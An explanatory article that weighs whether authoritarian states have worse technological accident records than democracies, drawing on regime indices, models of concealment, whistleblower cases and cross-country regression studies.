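# Whether authoritarian states have worse technological accident records than democracies

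## What is being compared, and what would count as a worse record

Technological accidents are failures of systems that people build and operate, such as reactor meltdowns, explosions in chemical stores and coal mines, train collisions, and leaks of pathogens from laboratories. They happen under every form of government. Political scientists, economists and safety researchers have studied in several ways whether they happen more often, or do more harm, under authoritarian governments, but have not settled the question. An authoritarian state here is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections and whose press and courts are not independent of those rulers. The question also comes up in the debate on artificial intelligence, where Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley have argued that China's record with older technologies is a warning about its AI.

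One of the two main answers is that secrecy and unaccountable power make technology more dangerous, because staff hide bad news and nobody outside the government can force it to act on what does come out. The other is that poor countries with weak administrations have more accidents, many authoritarian states are poor and weakly administered, and the form of government explains little once one allows for poverty and weak administration.

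### Secrecy or weak administration

In *What "Chernobyl" Teaches Us About the Superiority of Democracy*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Nygård and Dahl (2019) give the secrecy explanation in its most general form. They argue that an authoritarian government never gives up the option of violence and never accepts that judges have power over it, so nobody who lives under it is entirely safe, including officials. Frightened officials do not report bad news to their superiors. Nygård and Dahl's example is local economic statistics in China, which they say everyone knows are wildly exaggerated and no one dares to correct. Leaders therefore govern on false information, and they make matters worse by censoring what they do learn. At Chernobyl, several people knew that the reactors had serious flaws, but the regime suppressed the knowledge and nobody made the improvements that could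 have prevented the disaster. Nygård and Dahl conclude that authoritarian structures made Chernobyl "an unavoidable accident".

The essay's argument doesn't support the word "unavoidable", and the essay itself grants that the catastrophe could have been avoided. Authoritarian states have also run many dangerous plants for decades without a disaster. It is plausible that disasters are more likely where bad news isn't passed on reliably, because known hazards stay unrepaired for longer and some eventually kill people. But the essay supports this with one case and doesn't compare it with any democracy's reactors. Reason's *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster, Not a Nuclear One* (2026) makes a similar argument but blames central planning as well as secrecy. Central planning is a separate variable, since an authoritarian state can have a market economy.

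The rival explanation is state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its own rules through trained officials, inspections and enforcement, whatever its regime type. Safety costs money, and poor countries tend to buy older equipment, underpay their inspectors, and have fewer fire engines and hospital beds near the plant. If poor countries are also more often authoritarian, a simple tally of accidents by regime type will make authoritarian rule look dangerous even if it has no effect of its own.

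Some autocracies are rich and some democracies are poor, and the two explanations make different predictions about these countries. The Gulf monarchies are rich and among the most autocratic states in the world, while Nepal is poor and holds real elections. If secrecy is what matters, the Gulf states should have worse records than equally wealthy democracies. If money and administration are what matter, they should do about as well as those democracies and much better than Nepal. However, the form of government may itself affect how competent the administration becomes, for instance by rewarding loyalty over skill. If it does, a researcher who compares only countries of equal capacity removes part of the effect she set out to measure.

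### Which states count as authoritarian

Researchers mostly take regime types from published indices. *The Polity Project*, from the Center for Systemic Peace, covers states of at least 500,000 people from 1800 to 2018 and places each on a 21-point scale, from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to +10 for a consolidated democracy. Its coders look at how the executive comes to office, what constrains it and how open political competition is. Polity classifies states scoring from −10 to −6 as autocracies, those scoring from +6 to +10 as democracies, and those in between as "anocracies".

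The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings from several thousand country experts. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, used those ratings to sort states into four regime types. To count as a democracy, a state must score above 2 on 0-to-4 scales for both genuine multiparty competition and free and fair elections. It must also score above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 index that combines 41 indicators of such things as free expression and free association. Democracies that also have the rule of law and effective checks on the executive are liberal democracies; other democracies are electoral democracies. States that fail to qualify as democracies are electoral autocracies if they hold multiparty elections for the chief executive and the legislature, and closed autocracies otherwise. Using this scheme, Nord, Altman and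 colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. China is a closed autocracy and Russia an electoral one.

A hybrid regime is a state that holds contested but unfair elections, or that scores between democracies and authoritarian states on the standard indices. Hybrid regimes include Polity's anocracies and many of V-Dem's electoral autocracies.

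Lührmann and colleagues concede that any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary, and they cite a count of at least 18 ways researchers have used Polity scores to identify democracies. Their typology differs from other datasets on 7 to 12 percent of country-years. Nord and colleagues mark 21 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to place with confidence, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators add that countries in different categories may be quite similar.

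How Russia is classified can depend heavily on the year. In 2000, when the submarine Kursk sank, Vladimir Putin won the presidency against ten other candidates with 52.9 percent of the vote. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Polity IV Country Report 2010* (2011) treats this as the first peaceful and democratic transfer of executive power in Russian history, and independent observers judged the election generally free and fair despite strong government influence over the media. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), however, argued that Putin did not inherit a consolidated democracy, because the system lacked independent courts, a powerful legislature and a vibrant party system. Both descriptions are consistent with a hybrid regime.

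The decline after that came in steps. In April 2001, a subsidiary of the state-owned gas company took over NTV, the only independent television station with national reach. In *Nations in Transit* (2005), the American monitoring organisation Freedom House rated Russia's electoral process 4.25 for 2001 and 6.00 for 2005, on a scale where 7 was then the worst mark. Freedom House also moved Russia from "partly free" to "not free" in its survey for 2004, and RFE/RL (2004) reported that none of the other 191 countries fell a category that year. For 2019, the year of the explosion at the Nyonoksa naval test range, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2020* (2020) gave the Russian opposition 0 points out of 4 for its chances of gaining power through elections. Trickett's *Russia*, a Freedom House country report on the same year, gave the country a democracy score of 1.39, on a scale where 7 was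 by then the best mark. Polity's coders were slower to mark Russia down. They still rated it +4, in the middle band, in 2010, and their published series ends the year before the Nyonoksa explosion.

The Kursk and Nyonoksa accidents therefore happened under different regimes, and classifying both as "authoritarian" requires an argument. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute the Kursk accident entirely to a democracy. The submarine sank in 2000, nine years after the Soviet Union ended, and a navy may keep the old regime's habits long after voters can choose a president.

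The classification of democracies has changed too. The Center for Systemic Peace scored the United States at +5 in 2020, one point short of a democracy, according to a notice quoted in the blog post *USA Downgraded from Democracy to Anocracy (“Part Democracy and Part Dictatorship”)*. V-Dem classified the country as a liberal democracy until 2025, when it fell one category to electoral democracy. An American accident in late 2020 would therefore count against democracies under V-Dem's classification and against hybrid regimes under the Center's. Most of the accidents in dispute are older, and for those it is safest to classify each state as it was in the year of the accident.

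### Four parts of an accident record

An accident record has four parts: how often accidents happen, how much harm they do, how openly governments and firms report them, and whether lessons from them lead to repairs. A country can do well on some of these and badly on others.

Two invented countries, one open and one secretive, each have a hundred chemical plants. The open country has ten fires a year, which kill five people. Its newspapers report every fire, and inspectors trace the causes and order repairs at similar plants. The secretive country has six fires a year, which kill thirty people. Officials announce only two of them, and the next year the same type of valve fails again. The secretive country has a better record on frequency but a worse one on deaths, disclosure and preventing repeat failures. Someone who counted only announced fires would conclude that it had a fifth as many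 as the open country, when it actually had three fifths as many. This distortion, which arises when some countries record or disclose a larger share of their accidents than others, is called reporting bias.

Nygård and Dahl's argument applies most directly to disclosure and learning. It implies that authoritarian states have more frequent accidents only if the hazards that secrecy leaves unrepaired cause more accidents than these governments prevent through advantages such as being able to close a mine overnight.

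### Counting accidents against activity

Raw death counts mislead because countries do very different amounts of dangerous work. Suppose one country digs 4,000 million tonnes of coal in a year and loses 400 miners, while another digs 50 million tonnes and loses 20. The large producer has twenty times the deaths but a quarter of the fatality rate (deaths divided by a measure of activity), at 0.1 per million tonnes against 0.4. Even these rates may not reflect a miner's own risk. If new machinery doubles the coal each miner digs and his yearly risk of death stays the same, deaths per tonne fall by half. The usual divisor is passenger-kilometres for railways and reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) for reactors. Ideally, the divisor for laboratories would be hours of work with dangerous pathogens, but that figure is hard to obtain.

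Accident rates are also hard to compare when disasters are rare. If a severe accident has probability *p* in any reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. If a country has had no severe accident in 500 reactor-years, we can therefore rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only rates above 3/500, or about one accident in 170 reactor-years. A neighbour with one severe accident in the same number of reactor-years has an estimated rate of one in 500, well within the range that the clean record allows. The two records are therefore very weak evidence that the countries' accident rates differ.

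### Famous disasters as a sample

To find out whether secrecy causes accidents, one needs to examine secretive organisations that had none and open ones that had several, as well as the known failures. Neither group is well known for its record. Popular arguments tend to start from a list that contains only failures, with Chernobyl on one side and Bhopal or Fukushima on the other.

Secrecy also distorts the list of known accidents, because successful cover-ups remove accidents from it and failed ones make accidents better known. Suppose two countries each have 100 accidents, ten of them large. One publishes everything, while the other hides 80 of its 90 small accidents but cannot hide the large ones. Outsiders see 100 accidents in the open country, a tenth of them large, and 20 in the secretive one, half of them large. The secretive country appears to have fewer but worse accidents, though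 the two records are identical. Storytelling also draws attention to disasters rather than to accidents that were prevented. Nygård and Dahl were writing about a television drama, and one about a reactor that a frightened hierarchy shut down in time would be hard to sell.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can identify how a form of government might raise or lower risk, but it gives little idea of how large the effects are. Researchers can use cross-country statistics to test whether accidents and deaths vary with regime type among states of similar wealth and capacity, but this requires comparable reports, which are often unavailable. Tests for falsified reporting can help. For example, if recorded deaths bunch just below an official limit, the size of the bunch gives some measure of how many deaths are missing from the record.

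Studies of policy changes inside China hold the regime more or less constant, so they can show that an authoritarian government cut deaths, and how, but not whether a democracy would have done better or worse. Accident investigations provide the most detail about causes. An inquiry may find that a manager suppressed a warning, but this happens in every country, so judging whether the regime contributed requires comparison with a similar accident in a democracy.

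Laboratory incident records are mainly evidence about disclosure, since a country that requires its laboratories to report incidents will appear to have more of them than one that does not. COVID-19 cannot be counted as a laboratory accident while its origin is disputed, but the Chinese government's handling of the information is still evidence about disclosure, whatever the origin was. Observing AI developers directly avoids having to draw conclusions about software from mines and reactors, but the record covers only a few years and much of it comes from the developers.

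## Why a regime might be more or less prone to accidents: the theories

Most theories of why authoritarian states might be less safe start with a subordinate who has bad news for his superiors. For example, a plant manager finds a cracked valve. If he reports it, his superiors may blame him for the crack and for the production lost in replacing it. If he keeps quiet, there will probably be no accident this year. Managers everywhere face this choice, and the theories differ over how much the form of government changes the odds that they report the problem.

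### How bad news gets stuck

Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels of officials before it reaches someone with the money and authority to act, and each level passes on 80 percent of the warnings it receives. Only about a third of warnings reach that person (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though no single official is especially timid. The arithmetic is the same for a Chinese ministry and an American company. In a democracy, however, warnings can also get around the hierarchy. A worker can go to an independent union, a victim's family can sue, and a journalist can print the story. Authoritarian governments restrict unions, courts and newspapers because they can become centres of opposition, so a warning that is blocked inside the hierarchy is more likely to stay there.

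Political deadlines add to the danger. If a leader has promised to open a railway on a national anniversary, an engineer who asks for three more months of testing is contradicting the leader, and no opposition party can take up his case. After an accident, officials also try to shift the blame to their subordinates. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* notes that investigators generally blame operators first, because the organisation then needs only better operators, not an overhaul. Its examples are mostly American, but a government that owns the plant, appoints the investigators and controls the courts has the same motive and fewer people who can contradict it.

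### Famine and the free press

The best-known argument that publicity prevents disasters is about famine. Sen (1999) argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Governments can usually prevent starvation, for instance by creating paid work so the poor can buy food, and a government that faces elections and critical newspapers has a strong reason to do so. China's famine of 1958–61 killed nearly 30 million people, and the policies behind it went uncorrected for three years because no opposition party or free press could attack them. Sen thought that political rights help to prevent economic and social disasters in general, though he called famine the easiest case to analyse.

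In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal checked the claim by plotting famines against V-Dem's score for freedom of expression. Very few had struck countries with above-average scores, and most of those were in collapsed states or among minorities that a government was targeting. His graphs don't adjust for income, so they cannot separate the effect of a free press from that of a government having the money to buy grain. The famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar is harder for Sen to explain, because India was by then a democracy with a free press. Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) used it to challenge his argument. De Waal cites research that attributes the government's inaction to the affected population being small and having little political influence. If that is right, publicity protects people only when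 their deaths would harm the government politically, which may not be true of migrant labourers in a private mine.

Accidents also differ from famines in ways that weaken the analogy. A famine takes months, anyone nearby can see it, and the remedy is well known, whereas an explosion takes seconds and the only earlier sign of danger may be a line in a maintenance log. Sen's argument should therefore apply best to known but unrepaired hazards and to repeat failures of the same kind.

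Zinnbauer (2024), in *Why media freedom matters*, reviewed more recent research for the Media Freedom Coalition, a group of governments that campaigns for press freedom. One study found that Indian state governments responded better to crop losses where more people read newspapers. Differences between regimes cannot explain this result, because all the states belong to one democracy. Another study counted frauds at large American companies and found that the media had detected 14 percent of them and the financial regulator 6 percent. In a study of companies in more than 130 countries, reported operational losses were more frequent and more severe where the press was freer. Zinnbauer's interpretation is that companies' losses are reported more accurately in those countries, which would make the difference a case of reporting bias.

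*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler who cannot see how hard his officials work. Free newspapers would show him which officials are failing, but they would also show citizens how badly he governs and so make a revolt more likely. A ruler who relies on oil revenue depends less on competent officials and has more to lose in a revolt, so he censors more. The paper finds that non-democracies with more oil tend to have less free media. If the model holds for safety, an authoritarian government may let reporters expose a negligent county official while it shields national projects and leaders from scrutiny. The model also gives a reason to doubt that the Gulf monarchies' wealth will make them as safe as rich democracies.

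### When an official conceals an accident

A simple model shows why the chance of exposure matters. An official whose plant has had an accident can report it and suffer a penalty *L*, or hide it and risk a larger penalty *H* if someone exposes him. If the chance of exposure is *p*, his expected penalty for hiding the accident is *p* × *H*, so he hides it whenever *p* × *H* is less than *L*. With *L* = 1 and *H* = 4, he hides it if *p* is below 0.25.

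Now suppose the government triples the penalty for having an accident. An official caught hiding one is punished for both the accident and the cover-up, so his original penalty of 4 consisted of 1 for the accident and 3 for the cover-up. The change raises *L* to 3 and *H* to 6, so he now conceals the accident if *p* is below 0.5. An official with a 40 percent chance of exposure used to report an accident, because hiding it carried an expected penalty of 1.6, compared with 1 for reporting it. Under the harsher law, he hides it, because the expected penalty for hiding it is 2.4, compared with 3 for reporting it.

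The government could restore the old threshold by raising the cover-up penalty from 3 to 9, but penalties have an upper limit, and once they reach it, only a greater chance of exposure will help. Harsher punishment for accidents still does some good. An official with a 40 percent chance of exposure now expects to lose 2.4 from an accident instead of 1, so he has more reason to prevent one. There may be fewer accidents as a result, but recorded accidents will fall by more than actual accidents. China's death ceilings, which tied officials' promotion to limits on accidental deaths, are a practical test of this.

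Economists have found a similar problem in company disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) revisits the "Dye paradox", in which higher damages awards can lead managers to disclose less overall. The paradox is weaker in the paper's own model, where, for instance, managers have more reason to disclose bad news promptly if early disclosure reduces the damages. The equivalent in the accident model is a lower *L* for officials who report quickly.

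The model treats the official as acting alone, but concealment usually needs the help of colleagues. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper on Britain's public health service, assumes that colleagues take the risk of jointly suppressing a report mainly when it is credible and damaging. If so, the warnings an organisation tries hardest to suppress are often true, in democracies as much as elsewhere.

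In the model, regime type matters mainly because independent newspapers, courts and unions all raise *p*. Large accidents also have a higher *p* because they are hard to hide. Concealment should therefore be most common for small accidents and near misses, which are also the events an industry can learn from with the least harm.

### What an authoritarian centre can do quickly

Some mechanisms favour authoritarian states. A central government that answers to no court can close a thousand small mines over their owners' objections and impose a new standard within months. In a democracy, the owners can sue, lobby the legislature or fund the opponents of the minister responsible. They can also withhold test results from the public as commercial secrets, and they may capture the regulator, so that it serves the industry it is supposed to supervise.

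Safety oversight in the United States has sometimes been weak. The federal workplace safety agency inspected a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia and declared it very safe, according to *Accidents, Normal*. Shortly afterwards, a toxic release there sent about 100 people to hospital, and the agency then called the plant an accident waiting to happen. American petrochemical companies also gave their most dangerous maintenance work to contractors with poorly trained staff, and those workers' deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics. A democracy's figures can therefore leave out deaths too, even without censorship.

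Central government can close dangerous plants only if it knows which ones they are, so its power works best when the danger is already public. In March 2019 China's aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX the day after the aircraft's second fatal crash, two days before the American regulator did. When a danger is known only locally, the centre has to rely on officials who have reason to hide it. The centre can also use its power to keep a plant open over an inspector's objections, so the effect on safety depends on what the leadership wants at the time.

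### Organisation and technology

Other scholars think that the design of a system and the organisation running it matter more than the country's government. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Accidents, Normal* explains the theory through two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. In a system with both properties, several small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are an inescapable part of the system, even if they are rare.

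The theory also includes a dilemma about authority. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions require decisions by the operators, the only people who can understand them. Managers tend to favour centralisation anyway. If authoritarian government strengthens that tendency, it should do the most damage in complex plants, though the entry does not compare regimes.

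Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers only system accidents, which *Accidents, Normal* describes as far less common than ordinary component failures. The paper classes Chernobyl, Challenger and Bhopal as avoidable accidents in which designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. People fail to prevent such accidents partly because of pressure to produce and biased investigations, and a government can make both better or worse. So even if Perrow is right about system accidents, politics could still have a large effect on the rest.

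Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also doubt the theory's predictions in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow's chart of industries implies that commercial aviation should be dangerous, but it is remarkably safe. Mining ranks fairly low on the chart, yet it has historically been very dangerous. They point out that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart. They also suggest that Perrow was misled by his familiarity with American nuclear power, since the United States had historically mandated one basic reactor design, which they call a "political artifact". Technology and politics are hard to separate because governments help to choose the technology.

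The political scientist Scott Sagan applied these ideas to nuclear weapons. His *Limits of Safety* used formerly classified archives to document close calls in the American arsenal, which had an apparently excellent safety record. A 1995 conference abstract of the same name gives three reasons why safety in such organisations is limited. Extra safety devices create hidden ways for several things to fail at once, failures spread quickly, and members protect their own interests instead of learning from near misses. None of these reasons depends on the form of government.

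Sagan still thought the type of government mattered. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* he treated the United States as a tough test for his theory, because it has a professional military under strong civilian control, and he expected any problems there to be worse elsewhere. He worried most about military-run states and states whose civilian leaders fear a coup, since such leaders promote officers for loyalty over competence. This concern doesn't apply to all authoritarian states, because some keep firm civilian control over the army. His evidence also shows how long a democracy can keep near misses secret when national security is involved. Researchers know more about American close calls than about those in other countries largely because the United States later opened its files.

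### Four warnings

Whistleblowers disclose dangers or wrongdoing that their organisations would rather keep quiet, and their cases give some idea of how these mechanisms work. In April 2003 China's health minister said that Beijing had only a dozen cases of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to two television stations that one military hospital alone had 60. Neither broadcast his letter, but the American magazine *Time* published his account. Within two weeks the government had dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official count almost tenfold. The authorities detained Jiang for several weeks in 2004, after he wrote another letter asking the Communist Party to reassess its 1989 crackdown on protesters. China held no independent public inquiry into the hidden SARS cases.

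Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private online group on 30 December 2019 that several patients had a SARS-like illness. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. The city's health authority had announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, so Li's message was not the only alert, but officials did not publicly confirm that the disease spread between people until 20 January. Li died of COVID-19 in February, and public anger led the central government to send investigators, who found the reprimand improper. The police withdrew it and apologised. The investigators' report covered Li's treatment but did not explain why officials had been slow to inform the public.

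In the United States, Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1985 he warned his managers in writing that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints could fail and kill a crew. The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, he and other engineers argued against launching in the forecast cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven astronauts died. Leveson and colleagues add that the joint's backup O-ring made the decision-makers overconfident, and that the first ring's failure caused the backup to fail. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission, which published the story of the overruled objections within five months of the accident. His colleagues shunned him and he left the company. NASA redesigned the joint, but after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators found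 that its managers had again grown used to a known fault.

Boeing's whistleblowers had less clear results. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the company in 2018 to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing carried on, and two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Investigators mainly blamed flight-control software, not the assembly faults Pierson had warned about. After retiring, he testified to a congressional committee. Its report criticised Boeing for withholding information and the aviation regulator for weak oversight. John Barnett, a former quality manager at another Boeing plant, accused the company of punishing him for reporting defects, which Boeing denied. He died in 2024 before he had finished giving evidence in his case, and the coroner ruled his death a suicide.

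In both countries, people in authority ignored or overruled accurate warnings, and some of those who gave the warnings suffered for it. An American employer could ruin a career, whereas the Chinese state could also use the police. Jiang's warning got the quickest response of the four, but only after a foreign magazine printed it. The countries differed most in their inquiries. American investigators questioned managers in public and published internal documents, while the Chinese investigators in Li's case worked for the government whose conduct was in question. A public finding may also help the next person who speaks up. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* argues that a confirmed record of colleagues suppressing a true report makes later reports more credible.

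Four famous cases cannot show how often warnings fail in either country, and the Chinese warnings were about epidemics while the American ones were about machines. If *p* is lower in China, more of its warnings will also have left no record.

### Predictions that evidence can test

If suppression is the main problem, authoritarian states should report suspiciously few small accidents compared with large ones, and people should keep dying from known faults for longer than in democracies of similar wealth. If a government punishes accidents more harshly but leaves the press and courts as they were, officially reported deaths should fall faster than deaths in records that officials cannot easily alter, such as insurance claims.

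If central power makes industry safer, actual deaths should fall sharply in the industries the leadership cares about. If those gains depend on leaders' attention, they should shrink when leaders turn to other matters. If safety depends on state capacity, it should improve more steadily as a country grows richer and trains more inspectors, even without political reform.

On Perrow's theory, two countries running the same complex reactor design should have similar rates of system accidents whatever their governments. Differences between regimes should be larger in mines and factories, where most accidents are preventable. Reactor disasters are too rare to test the first prediction well, for the statistical reasons given earlier, but mines have enough accidents to allow a proper comparison.

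## Statistics across countries: regime type, wealth and state capacity

Several researchers have compared accidents across many countries and years, mostly using EM-DAT, an international disaster database run from a Belgian university. EM-DAT lists an event if it reportedly killed at least ten people, if it injured, affected or made homeless at least a hundred, or if the government declared an emergency or asked for foreign help. Its technological disasters include explosions, gas leaks, radiation accidents, and plane, train, ship and road accidents, so a bus crash that kills twelve people and a reactor meltdown each count as one disaster.

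### Comparing a country with itself

The broadest of these studies, Tselios and Tompkins's *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, covers 224 countries from 1960 to 2016. About 20 percent of its country-years (one country in one year) had at least one technological disaster. The countries most likely to have one in a given year were the United States, Brazil, Spain, the Philippines, India and Indonesia. Most of these were democracies for much of the period, but they are also populous and have a lot of traffic and industry, so we can't infer much about regime type from the raw list.

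To adjust for such differences, Tselios and Tompkins use a fixed-effects logit model. If *p* is the probability that country *i* has a disaster in year *t*, the model is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *cᵢ* + *φₜ* + *β*₁ × (economic and social factors) + *β*₂ × (political factors)

The constant *cᵢ* absorbs everything about a country that stays the same, such as its land area and terrain, and *φₜ* absorbs whatever affects all countries in a given year. The model therefore relies only on changes within each country. It can be used to test whether Norway had disasters more often in the years when it was richer, more crowded or better governed, but not to compare Norway with Saudi Arabia. If a country's regime never changed, *cᵢ* absorbs the effect of the regime too.

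Tselios and Tompkins conclude that social and economic factors matter more than politics. Their results for all disasters together support this, since higher income, more education and lower population density all go with a lower risk. Their results for technological disasters alone are weaker. Education has no significant effect. The coefficient on income is −0.15 in the basic model, which is not significant. It becomes −0.38 and significant when they add the shares of industry and services in the economy, but +0.93 and significant when they add investment and productivity instead.

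Only population density has a consistently strong effect. In the basic model, a doubling of density multiplies the odds of a technological disaster by about six. But a country's land area hardly changes, so density in this model effectively measures population growth, and a country with twice as many people also has more buses, ferries and factories. Tselios and Tompkins also ran a model that compares countries with one another as well as with themselves over time. In that model, a doubling of density raises the odds by only about 27 percent, and a doubling of income per head lowers them by about 20 percent. Richer countries therefore have technological disasters less often than poor ones, but there is little evidence that a given country has them less often as it grows richer. Something else that rich countries share, possibly democracy, may explain the difference.

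The study's closest measure to a democracy index is the World Bank's "voice and accountability" score, which records how far experts, firms and citizens think people in a country can choose their government, speak and organise freely, and read free media. It runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. A one-point rise goes with about 50 percent higher odds of a technological disaster (coefficient +0.41), but the estimate is not statistically significant. For all disasters together the coefficient is +0.65 and significant, so countries recorded disasters more often as they became freer. Tselios and Tompkins found this surprising and suspected the quality of the data.

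The coefficient of 0.41 is not significant even at the 10 percent level, so its standard error must be above 0.25. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs at least from 8 percent lower odds to two and a half times the odds. The data do not support the claim that freedom reduces technological disasters, but they are too imprecise to show that it has no effect.

Two features of the design add to the uncertainty. The World Bank's measure begins in 1996, after the transitions to democracy in southern Europe, Latin America and the former Soviet bloc, so the model misses most of the large regime changes of the past half-century. The model also drops countries that had a technological disaster in every year or in none, because their outcomes never vary. That probably excludes China and India, the two countries of most interest for this question.

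### Corruption and administrative quality

If the state-capacity explanation is right, measures of honest and competent administration should predict accidents better than measures of freedom do. Yamamura (2011) tested one version of this in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, using data on 98 countries from 1984 to 2008. He proposed that corruption causes accidents in two ways. Corrupt officials sell licences to pilots and drivers who could not pass the test. They also steer public money from maintenance to new construction, which offers larger bribes, so existing roads and power lines decay.

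Yamamura counted each country's disasters per year instead of recording only whether any occurred. More than half of the country-years had none, while China, India and Nigeria averaged more than ten a year, so he used a negative binomial model, which suits counts with many zeros and a few very high values. He measured corruption with two indices, one from a commercial risk-rating firm and one from the World Bank, both scored from 0 to 6 with higher scores meaning less corruption. With country and year fixed effects, a one-point increase in the firm's index was associated with about 9 percent fewer disasters, and a one-point increase in the World Bank's with about 19 percent fewer. Higher income was also associated with fewer disasters.

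He included no measure of democracy. In a footnote, he acknowledges that the effect of corruption seems to depend on the degree of democracy, and he relies on the country constants to control for it. Those constants can control for democracy only in countries where the regime stayed the same, and between 1984 and 2008 Chile, Hungary, South Korea and Ghana all became democracies. If democratisation made those countries both less corrupt and safer, the whole improvement would appear in the model as an effect of lower corruption. The sample also leaves out Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which are among the authoritarian states that matter most here.

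Corruption tends to go with other weaknesses that nobody has measured, so Yamamura also tried instrumental variables, which are traits that influence corruption but are supposed to affect disasters in no other way. He chose a country's legal tradition, French or British, and the Catholic share of its population. With country constants included, he estimated that a one-point improvement on the first index cuts disasters by 74 to 92 percent. That is hard to believe, since one point is less than the typical spread between countries on that index. Legal tradition may well affect safety directly, for instance by making it easier or harder for injured workers to sue, and if so, the method gives the wrong answer. The estimates of 9 and 19 percent are more plausible.

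Even these findings fit poorly with the other study. Tselios and Tompkins used the same disaster database and six World Bank governance measures, including the one for corruption. Higher scores mean better governance on all six, so a protective effect would appear as a negative coefficient.

| Measure of governance | All disasters | Natural | Technological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and accountability | +0.65* | +0.44 | +0.41 |
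| Political stability | +0.19 | +0.23 | −0.24 |
| Government effectiveness | +0.24 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Regulatory quality | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Rule of law | +0.11 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Control of corruption | +0.54* | +0.37 | +0.29 |

*Coefficients from Tselios and Tompkins, 1996–2016. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.*

None of the six measures, including the two closest to state capacity (government effectiveness and regulatory quality), has a significant effect on whether a technological disaster occurs in a given year. The coefficient on control of corruption has the opposite sign to Yamamura's. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. If better administration cut a country's disasters from twelve a year to six, Yamamura's model would show a large improvement, but a model that records only whether there was a disaster would show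 none. The capacity explanation has somewhat more support than the freedom explanation in these regressions, but only in one of the two studies.

### Markets and trade

Two studies by Blanton and Peksen examine economic policy. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (2018) studied 127 countries from 1981 to 2011 and found that those with more liberal economies had more major industrial disasters. Business-friendly regulation and openness to foreign trade and capital both contributed. *Dying for Globalization?* (2017) covered 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found that economic globalisation was associated with more industrial accidents. Policies that removed barriers to trade and capital had a stronger effect than trade and investment themselves, which suggests that the danger comes partly from governments relaxing their rules to attract business, and not only from having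 more factories.

Both studies are relevant to how researchers should look for democracy's effect, though neither's main finding is about democracy. In eastern Europe and much of Latin America, elections and market reforms arrived within a few years of each other. A researcher who measures only one may attribute the other's effect to it, so democratisation could look dangerous when the cause was hasty deregulation. Authoritarian governments have also opened their economies, as China did from 1978, and their workers usually have no independent union to resist when a factory owner saves on fire exits to meet a foreign buyer's demand for lower prices.

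The results on economic policy aren't stable either. In Yamamura's longer sample, more trade is associated with more disasters if the model leaves out constants for each year, and with fewer if it includes them. Tselios and Tompkins find that technological disasters become more likely as a country's tax revenue grows, while Yamamura finds fewer disasters where government consumption is larger. Tselios and Tompkins also find that a larger capital stock lowers the risk in a model that compares countries only with themselves, but raises it in a model that also compares them with one another. They take the first result as evidence that investment prevents disasters, but the second doesn't support this. Economists measure trade and investment fairly well, yet the estimated effects of both change direction between models, so we should be cautious about any estimate these models give for democracy.

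### Sanctions as a test of regimes

*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), by the political scientists McLean and Whang, comes closest to a direct test of regime type. They reason that economic sanctions, like a recession, affect safety in two opposite ways. Factories run less, so they have fewer accidents, but firms also earn less and cut their spending on safety. A government can prevent those cuts by enforcing its safety rules, and has a stronger reason to do so if angry citizens can vote it out. McLean and Whang find that damage from accidents rises under sanctions in non-democracies but not in democracies.

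This finding is evidence for a specific mechanism, electoral accountability under financial pressure, but it doesn't show that democracies have better accident records in general. Suppose accidents normally cost an authoritarian state 100 million dollars a year and a democracy 120 million, and sanctions raise the authoritarian state's losses to 150 million but don't change the democracy's. The finding would still hold, even though the democracy had the worse record in every year without sanctions.

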